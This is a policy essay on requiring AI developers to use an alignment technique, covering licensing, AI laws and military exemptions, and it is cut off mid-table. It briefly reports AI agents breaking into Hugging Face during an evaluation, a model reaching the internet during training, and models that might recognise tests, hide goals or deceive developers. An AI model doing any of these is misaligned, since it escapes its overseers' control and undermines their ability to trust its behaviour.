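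The sample technique shows how much delay a licence can justify. Suppose licensing makes every developer use the technique but delays each model by $t$ months, and each month costs society $c$ million dollars. The net benefit per developer is $500 - ct$ million. With fines alone there is no delay, but only a share $s$ of developers comply, so the benefit is $500s$ million. Licensing does better only if

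$$s < 1-\frac{ct}{500}.$$

If delay costs $100 million a month, a one-month review is better than fines when fewer than 80% of developers would otherwise comply. A ten-month review would cost $1 billion and be worse than no mandate. Ten months is the FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug after it accepts the application. If delay costs $1 billion a month, even a one-month review does more harm than good. Society loses less than the developer because customers can keep using the previous model, but short reviews are still better by these estimates. Inspectors could save more time by checking the record while training continues.

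### Permission at release can come too late

Unlike a drug sitting in a warehouse, an AI model can do harm before its release, because it can act during training and testing and its developer may use it for months before any customer does. A release licence would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents responsible were taking part in an internal evaluation. Nor would it have stopped the model that gained limited access to the internet in September, which had not finished training.

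A law could attach a duty to any of six points in a model's life:

| Trigger point | Evidence available | What could already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plan, data, reward code and security, with results from smaller or earlier models | Nothing involving this model |
| During training | Part of the training record and tests of saved checkpoints | The model escapes from its training environment |
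| Before internal use | The full record, the finished weights and the first tests | Harm during training or testing |
| Before it helps build its successor | Logs of early internal work | Harm during internal use |
| Before release | Longer logs and outside tests | Theft of the weights, or a hidden flaw passed on to a successor |
| After release | Customers' experience and incident reports | Harm to the public |

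Evidence about a model improves as its development proceeds, but the danger also grows, so there is no ideal point at which to require permission. Waiting until release can lose most of the technique's value. Suppose 10% of the risk that the sample technique removes arises during training and testing, 40% during internal use and 50% after release. A developer that needed a licence only for release could use the untreated model internally and apply the technique just before release. Society would then get $500 million of the $1 billion benefit, which equals the technique's cost and leaves no net gain. If the developer had to apply the technique before internal use, the net gain would be $400 million.

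In September, OpenAI proposed an earlier check, saying that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In a safety case at that point, a developer can argue that it would notice and contain misbehaviour during the next stage of training, but it can't show that the finished model will be aligned. Under a technique mandate, the developer could also state when it will apply the technique and which results would make it stop.

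Such a rule amounts to notification if the developer only has to file the document. The stricter version is licensing, where a regulator has to accept the document before training continues, which could interrupt a single run several times. Licensing would be premature, given that OpenAI itself admits these documents can't yet match those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Powers in force and in proposed laws

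The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is enough to deter it from omitting the sample technique if the chance of a full fine is above 75%.

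These powers are weaker before release. The act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and its duties don't clearly cover a model that a company uses only for its own work.

The main American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, according to the July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day.

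The bill's real power is the emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains how it would work:

1. The Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 and needs a fresh finding for renewal.
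3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

An order can depend on whether a developer has specified safeguards in place, so the Secretary could suspend a model until its developer applied an alignment technique. This would be a mandate for one company at a time. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is also a crime. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, the maximum penalty for one violation is $450 million, the same amount the sample developer saves by refusing the technique.

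That stage is hard to reach because skipping the sample technique raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, and a court might well doubt that this makes a catastrophe imminent. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the related criticism that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm, but the government can act only on large events. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that such proposals also have to settle what evidence triggers a shutdown, who has authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

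Trahan's November revision includes corrective orders. These could suit a technique mandate better than suspensions would if a regulator could issue them whenever a developer skipped a required step, without having to predict a disaster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

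The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill came days after the Hugging Face break-in but appears not to cover it, because the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

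Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California's expert group has also recommended that the state be able to order an immediate emergency shutdown, and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

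Anthropic's draft bill uses similar thresholds for harm but gives the decision to a judge. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect before a judge reviews it. Anthropic's version better protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons. It would be slower in an emergency, though American judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours.

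### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed giving governments broader powers than his company's draft bill would. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out his five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release.
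2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to accept them, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. **A waiting period.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next generation of frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period.
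5. **Capability tied to safeguards.** Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power. A cap restricts careful and careless developers equally, whereas the fifth principle lets a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough. It is also the closest of the five to requiring a particular technique, because a regulator could make a known alignment technique one of the required safeguards above a threshold. But Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds, and Anthropic struggled to tell whether its models had reached the thresholds in its old policy.

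The waiting period is simpler to enforce because nobody has to measure alignment. It also gives people time to study a model before any flaw can pass to its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps are useful as trials of the rules, but Anthropic can abandon them at any time.

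The writer thezvi supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and tests will have much effect. A company could write a report that satisfied the law without taking it seriously. He says Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Requiring a known alignment technique would leave less room for this, because inspectors can check some of the technique's steps.

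### Licences and bans

Some proposals would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers could not deploy a model unless they complied with the testing programme, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity. The bill, as published on congress.wiki, would also require a plan that uses the test results to recommend certification and licensing rules. Gathering evidence before designing the licence is sensible, because regulators need to be able to check its conditions.

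Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies as well as models. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval every ten years to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework without bill text and doesn't define "AI company". Approving a company every ten years would be a poor way to enforce a technique that developers have to apply to each model, although executives would also have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

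Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Casar replied to Amodei, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A serious argument for a ban is that if models can recognise tests and hide their goals, a licence that depends on passing tests will eventually go to a dangerous model. Better-staffed reviews and larger fines would not solve that problem.

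The practical problem is deciding what to ban. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured computer systems. If either ability alone were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already use. Amodei argues that a pause could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. The backers of the ban are right that no test available in 2026 could prove a superintelligent model safe. Nobody has a technique that reliably aligns such models, though one would weaken the case for the ban.

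### Objections to giving regulators these powers

Guha and colleagues' most basic objection to licensing is that a regulator can't sensibly grant or refuse permission without agreed standards and people able to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises a published blueprint for a federal framework because its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits would rely on methods that don't yet exist. The lack of standards and methods is a good reason not to require proof that a model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to a licence or notice that only requires evidence of a particular training step, since hashes, logs and repeated segments can already provide some of that evidence.

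They also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raised the same problem after Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that incumbents with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules to keep others out.

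In June, however, Amodei had proposed limiting the power to block models to four named risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act adds written reasons, expiry dates and court review. These limits work better for a power to halt than for a licence, because an official who misuses a power to halt has to sign an order and defend it in court, while one who controls licences can damage a company by leaving its application unanswered. A notice period with a fixed deadline avoids this problem, because the developer can proceed if the regulator doesn't respond.

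Licensing can also burden small firms, which have fewer lawyers and less money to survive a delay. Jayapal's plan is open to this objection because even small AI companies would need charters. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids it because its audits apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Such thresholds don't fully answer Le Pogam, since a start-up that grew past them would have to meet rules its larger rivals had helped to write. Those rules would be easier to meet if the technique were publicly documented and there were an inexpensive way to demonstrate compliance.

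The White House objects to strict requirements more generally. In its March framework, it sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February it told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to produce safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam says the administration favours voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

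The administration's concern about delay is reasonable, because on the sample figures delay can cost more than the technique is worth. But its voluntary approach gives the sample developer no financial reason to spend the $500 million. A notification rule would address both problems. A developer could file its plan for applying the technique before it started training, and its training record before it used the model internally. After each filing, it could proceed in 30 days unless the regulator objected. If it filed both while work continued, the rule might cause almost no delay. If it skipped the technique, the regulator would order a halt and fine it more than it had saved, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

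## Exemptions for government and the military

A government can require every private developer to align its models and still excuse its own armed forces. Safety laws for reactors, aircraft and pollution have often excused them, and the first AI laws partly do so too. There are four kinds of exemption:

- An exemption for a user covers a body such as an army, whatever it does.
- An exemption for a purpose covers anyone doing a certain kind of work, such as national security.
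- An exemption for a contractor covers a private developer while it works for the government.
- A waiver lets an official suspend a rule for a limited time, usually in an emergency.

### The clauses in current AI laws

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. Under the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still covered by the act. The exemption also refers only to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer that sells a frontier model in Europe probably keeps its duties even if an army buys a system built on that model. Under Article 46, national authorities can also allow a high-risk system into use for a limited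 period before its checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" under Article 3(4). Under Article 3(2), a country doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency therefore has a standard to meet, but the treaty doesn't require the country to let anyone check whether the agency meets it.

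California, New York and Illinois all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The same words appear in the AGORA copy of California's act, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), which the governor signed on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The developer is still covered and must plan for a model that escapes during training, but not for harm that the military causes by using the model lawfully. New York and Illinois also apply their duties only to nongovernmental developers, so a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would have none. States can't regulate federal agencies directly, so Congress would have to impose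 those duties.

California goes further and exempts contractors where its act "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. New York's bill has no such clause, and its only named exceptions are for university research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. If California's act required an alignment technique, the Pentagon could cancel the requirement for a particular model by writing a conflicting term into its contract with the developer.

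Federal guidance does not require any training technique. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI but excluded national security systems. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for a review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary can waive for urgent military need. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The National Security Agency tests models under an executive order of 2 June, but only if developers volunteer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

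### One model with two customers

A developer might train one model, sell the public access to it, and supply a copy to a defence ministry, which has it trained further for military work. Something like this already happens. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had begun to use "military-tuned" frontier models.

A rule on how a model is used can exempt the military without making the public's copy less safe. For example, the law could forbid companies to let the model act without human approval but allow the military to do so. It is harder to exempt the military from a rule on training, because its copy and the public's come from the same training run. If the exemption covered the whole run, the public's copy would lose the technique too. If it covered only the military's copy, the developer would save almost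 nothing, since it would still have to pay for the technique for the public's copy.

The exemption starts to matter when the developer separates the ministry's copy of the model from the non-exempt one. Tice and colleagues used documents that worked even when added late in training, so a developer could split off the ministry's copy just before adding them. The ministry could also take the finished model and undo the technique with further training.

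The sample technique shows which of these arrangements would do the most damage. As before, half of the risk it removes is assumed to arise after release. The table gives society's net gain or loss per developer from the mandate, depending on how much of the risk after release comes from the ministry.

| What the exemption allows | Ministry accounts for 10% of the risk after release | Ministry accounts for 50% |
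|---|---|---|
| Only the ministry's copy goes without the technique | gain of $450 million | gain of $250 million |
| The developer treats only the public's copy, just before release | loss of $50 million | loss of $250 million |

Exempting only the ministry's copy of a model loses part of the requirement's benefit, but an exemption that lets the developer keep and use a model without the alignment technique for months loses all of it, even if the ministry is a small customer. Any exemption should therefore begin only when the ministry's copy leaves the developer.

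### Reactors, mercury and helicopters

US naval reactors are outside the civilian licensing system but are strictly overseen by Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department that controls their design, trains the crews and inspects the ships. Its director serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of earlier decisions. The programme reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with 228 people aboard, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

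This is an excellent record, but it doesn't prove that the Navy's reactors are safer than licensed ones. American civilian power reactors have had one major core meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one in four chance of no meltdown. The record does support the idea that a strict internal system can do about as well as licensing. Military control alone doesn't ensure safety, since a Soviet submarine reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985 and killed ten people. The American programme also gets outside scrutiny, because the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval designs even though it doesn't license them.

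The Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had much less outside scrutiny. In the 1950s and early 1960s it used mercury to make material for hydrogen bombs, and more than 200,000 pounds of it got into a nearby creek. The government kept the size of the losses secret until 1983. The Energy Department then argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from the hazardous waste law, but a federal court rejected that argument in 1984. Most of the mercury had escaped before Congress passed the modern environmental laws, so the claimed exemption didn't cause the original pollution. But it helped keep inspectors out, and the clean-up was still going on four decades later.

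Aviation law exempts particular flights, so a helicopter needs a civil airworthiness certificate for a commercial job but not when it flies as a "public aircraft" on government business. In August 2008 a contractor's helicopter carrying firefighters for the US Forest Service crashed in California, killing nine people. Investigators found that the contractor had understated the helicopter's weight, and criticised both the Forest Service and the Federal Aviation Administration for insufficient oversight. An AI developer with a military contract could likewise have two regulators and still get too little oversight.

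Contractors can also escape liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer. He had drowned after a crash at sea, and the family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a defective design if three conditions are met:

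1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government didn't.

A developer could use this defence if the Pentagon had approved a detailed training plan that left out the sample technique, but would have a harder time if the Pentagon had only ordered a capable model. The third condition gives the developer a good reason to disclose any misalignment it finds. It also discourages looking for misalignment, since the developer only has to disclose what it knows.

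### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed the frontier developer Anthropic to loosen its safeguards and punished it for refusing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. He relied on two laws that together let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

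Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first decision, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier after this ruling, but couldn't use its security powers to punish Anthropic for the disagreement.

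On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other decision. The relevant law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", whereas the law in the California case is about adversaries. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required proof of malicious intent.

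The ruling covers training as well as contract terms. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't change the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

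On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic and warned that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank aligned with President Trump sided with the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

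The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the court had not announced a decision two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Other parts of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could use the company's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through a government cloud service.

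OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If so, the Pentagon can accept such limits, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been partly about who decides when they apply.

A legal mandate would have strengthened a developer in Anthropic's position. If every developer had to include a safeguard, the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers, and a developer that kept it would only be obeying the law. A clause like California's would remove that protection, because the Pentagon could demand a contract term that conflicts with the mandate.

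The dispute was mainly about what a customer may do with a model, but alignment techniques also deal with a model that deceives its developer or escapes its control. An army has good reason to want protection from that. A mandate limited to deception and loss of control should therefore cause much less conflict than one that also required refusals. Some conflict could remain, because a model that learned from anti-scheming training to avoid all secrecy might refuse to help plan a surprise attack. The rule would have to require the model to be honest with the people in charge of it, which would still let it help them deceive an enemy.

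### Secrecy, speed and a middle course

The best argument for an exemption is secrecy. A training record for a military model could reveal how an army plans to use it, and an inspector could leak the record or lose it to a spy. Choosing inspectors carefully is a better response to that risk than having none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already reviews classified reactor designs. Illinois will let developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their notes and copies, partly to protect national security.

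Speed matters more when using a model than when training it. In a crisis, an army uses models that developers trained months earlier, so applying the technique to the shared model wouldn't delay the army. But a ministry might need to retrain its own copy within days, too soon for a 30-day notice period. It could use the new version immediately and send the inspectors its records afterwards.

Supporters of exemptions also argue that adversaries will have no such rules. This would matter if the technique made models much less capable. A loss of 9 points of reasoning accuracy might be too much for a model that intercepts missiles. But commanders are also worse off if a model hides its actions from them.

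The main argument against an exemption is that it would leave the most dangerous uses of AI outside the requirement. A military model may control weapons or work inside classified networks, and few outsiders would notice if it misbehaved. Looser rules for national security projects would also give developers a reason to describe more of their research as national security work.

The most sensible compromise is to hold the armed forces to an equivalent standard, enforced within the government. The defence ministry would apply the required technique, or show that another method worked at least as well, and inspectors with security clearances would check its records. The inspectors should report to someone outside the chain of command. Otherwise they would depend on the people they inspect, as did the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator.

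Congress could model an emergency exemption on the hazardous waste law, which lets the president exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time in the "paramount interest of the United States" and requires the president to report every exemption to Congress. In 1995 President Clinton exempted an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, from any duty to disclose classified information about its waste. Former workers had sued, saying that burning waste there had made them ill, and secrecy kept them from getting the evidence they needed. Later presidents kept renewing the exemption, so the one-year limit achieved little. An AI law could let the president waive the requirement to use the technique for 60 days and require a vote of Congress for any longer waiver.

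## Competition between countries and between states

A country that requires an alignment technique slows its own developers, or makes their models more expensive or less capable. Developers elsewhere aren't held back this way, so they may catch up and take the lead with models that nobody has aligned. The world could then be in more danger than if the first country had required nothing. Critics in the United States usually worry about China taking the lead. When campaigners called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

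The objection rests on four assumptions:

- The alignment tax is large.
- The country's lead is small enough for the tax to use it up.
- Rivals would not adopt the technique themselves.
- Staying ahead matters more than preventing the accidents that the technique would prevent.

### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each have one leading developer. The sample technique costs $500 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which $600 million would fall in the developer's own country and $400 million in the other. If only one country requires the technique, the other gains $300 million by moving ahead, and the first loses $300 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with A's first.

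| | B requires the technique | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A requires the technique | −500, −500 | −1,200, −300 |
| A doesn't | −300, −1,200 | −1,000, −1,000 |

Whatever country B does, country A loses $200 million less by not requiring the technique, and the same is true for B. But if neither requires it, each loses twice as much as it would if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, the objection is right about a country acting alone, but it is also a good argument for an agreement to require the technique.

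Let $c$ be the cost of the technique, $g$ the value of the lead, $H$ the total harm the technique prevents and $h$ the share of that harm that would fall at home. A country should require the technique on its own if

$$c + g < hH,$$

while both countries gain from a joint requirement if $c < H$. If the technique cost less than $300 million, A should therefore require it whatever B did. At the full $500 million, A should act alone only if more than $800 million of the $1 billion would fall at home. The more of the harm that crosses the border, the weaker the case for acting alone, but the case for an agreement stays the same.

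### What models of a race add

In the table a country either requires the technique or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and $\mu$. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, each of $n$ teams chooses

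$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

When enmity between teams ($e$) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners ($\mu$) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving $e$ or doubling $\mu$ reduces the chance to zero. A small alignment tax should have a similar effect, because a team would then gain little by skipping the technique.

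If both teams in this race know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close rival takes more risks. International inspections could add to this danger by revealing capabilities, but they can also help by showing whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two competitors stop at a predictable point if each sees immediately when the other has stopped, but may both race until disaster if that news travels slowly enough. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country applies the technique and reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are. Even then, the paper finds that faster detection can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first when they only partly trust each other.

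In a model by Roussel and colleagues, the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. If the harm is great enough, each country pauses out of self-interest. If it is smaller, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. If it is smaller still, they race, especially when they are nearly level. A country with a large lead may pause even while its rival races. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban. Countries should find a technique mandate easier to accept than a pause, since development would continue.

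Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. Participants were more likely to take the risk after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to take it more often. These results came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses registered in advance. Governments may also behave differently from paid volunteers.

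### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If a required technique delayed an American model by six months, it would use up most of a seven-month lead, while a two-week delay would use up little of it.

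A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from a scenario and hasn't measured them. If they are roughly right, a one-month delay would shorten the lead by about a twelfth.

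The lead may also be worth less than the objection assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If that is right, $g$ is smaller and a country has more reason to act alone. Assuming that rivals won't be careful can also lead them to be less careful. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter proposals to avoid falling behind the other country.

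### Whether strict rules drive companies away

Economists have studied a similar worry about pollution rules for decades, that strict rules drive industry elsewhere. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that American counties regulated strictly under the Clean Air Act lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties regulated lightly. Some of those jobs probably moved to the lightly regulated counties, which would make the national loss smaller. Rema Hanna (2010) found that the same law led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%.

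The rules moved some production but didn't cause an exodus. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that the effects on trade, jobs and the location of factories were real but small compared with influences such as the quality of local workers and distance from customers. For a frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue, the sample technique would cost 2.5% of one year's revenue. Moving abroad to avoid that cost would mean finding new data centres, electricity and staff. A technique that badly damaged performance would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

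Developers also can't avoid the rule by moving if it covers every model sold in the country. Companies that sell in the European Union often adopt its rules worldwide because making two versions costs more, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". In 2023, for example, Apple gave new iPhones everywhere the charging port the EU required. The effect occurs only when the market is too valuable to abandon and the product is hard to split into versions.

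Training fits the second condition well if the technique shapes the whole run, since few developers would pay for two runs. But if the technique works when added late, as Tice and colleagues' documents did, a developer could make an aligned version for the strict market alone. Developers can also stay out of a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A sales rule also doesn't apply to a Chinese developer that sells only in China, or to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

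### How safety treaties dealt with outsiders

The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Two years later, 13 countries signed a convention requiring lifeboat places for everyone, but the First World War kept it from taking effect, and a new version didn't take effect until 1933. Shipowners could still register their ships in countries that enforced the rules loosely, and many did. Governments responded by enforcing the rules at their own ports. Under a 1978 agreement, a country applies the convention's standards to every ship that enters its harbours, even one from a country that never signed. European port inspectors have coordinated their checks since 1982 and can detain unsafe ships.

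Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's aircraft certificates if these meet common minimum standards. Since 1999 the UN's aviation agency has audited how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights there. Mexico's airlines faced this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023. The restriction gives a country's airlines a strong reason to press their government to improve its supervision.

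The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and later restricted trade in products that contained them, so countries that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. It also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined once the fund existed, and by 2009 every country in the UN had ratified the treaty. The trade restrictions alone might not have achieved this, because companies had also developed affordable substitutes that lowered the cost of complying.

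| Regime | Pressure on outsiders | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
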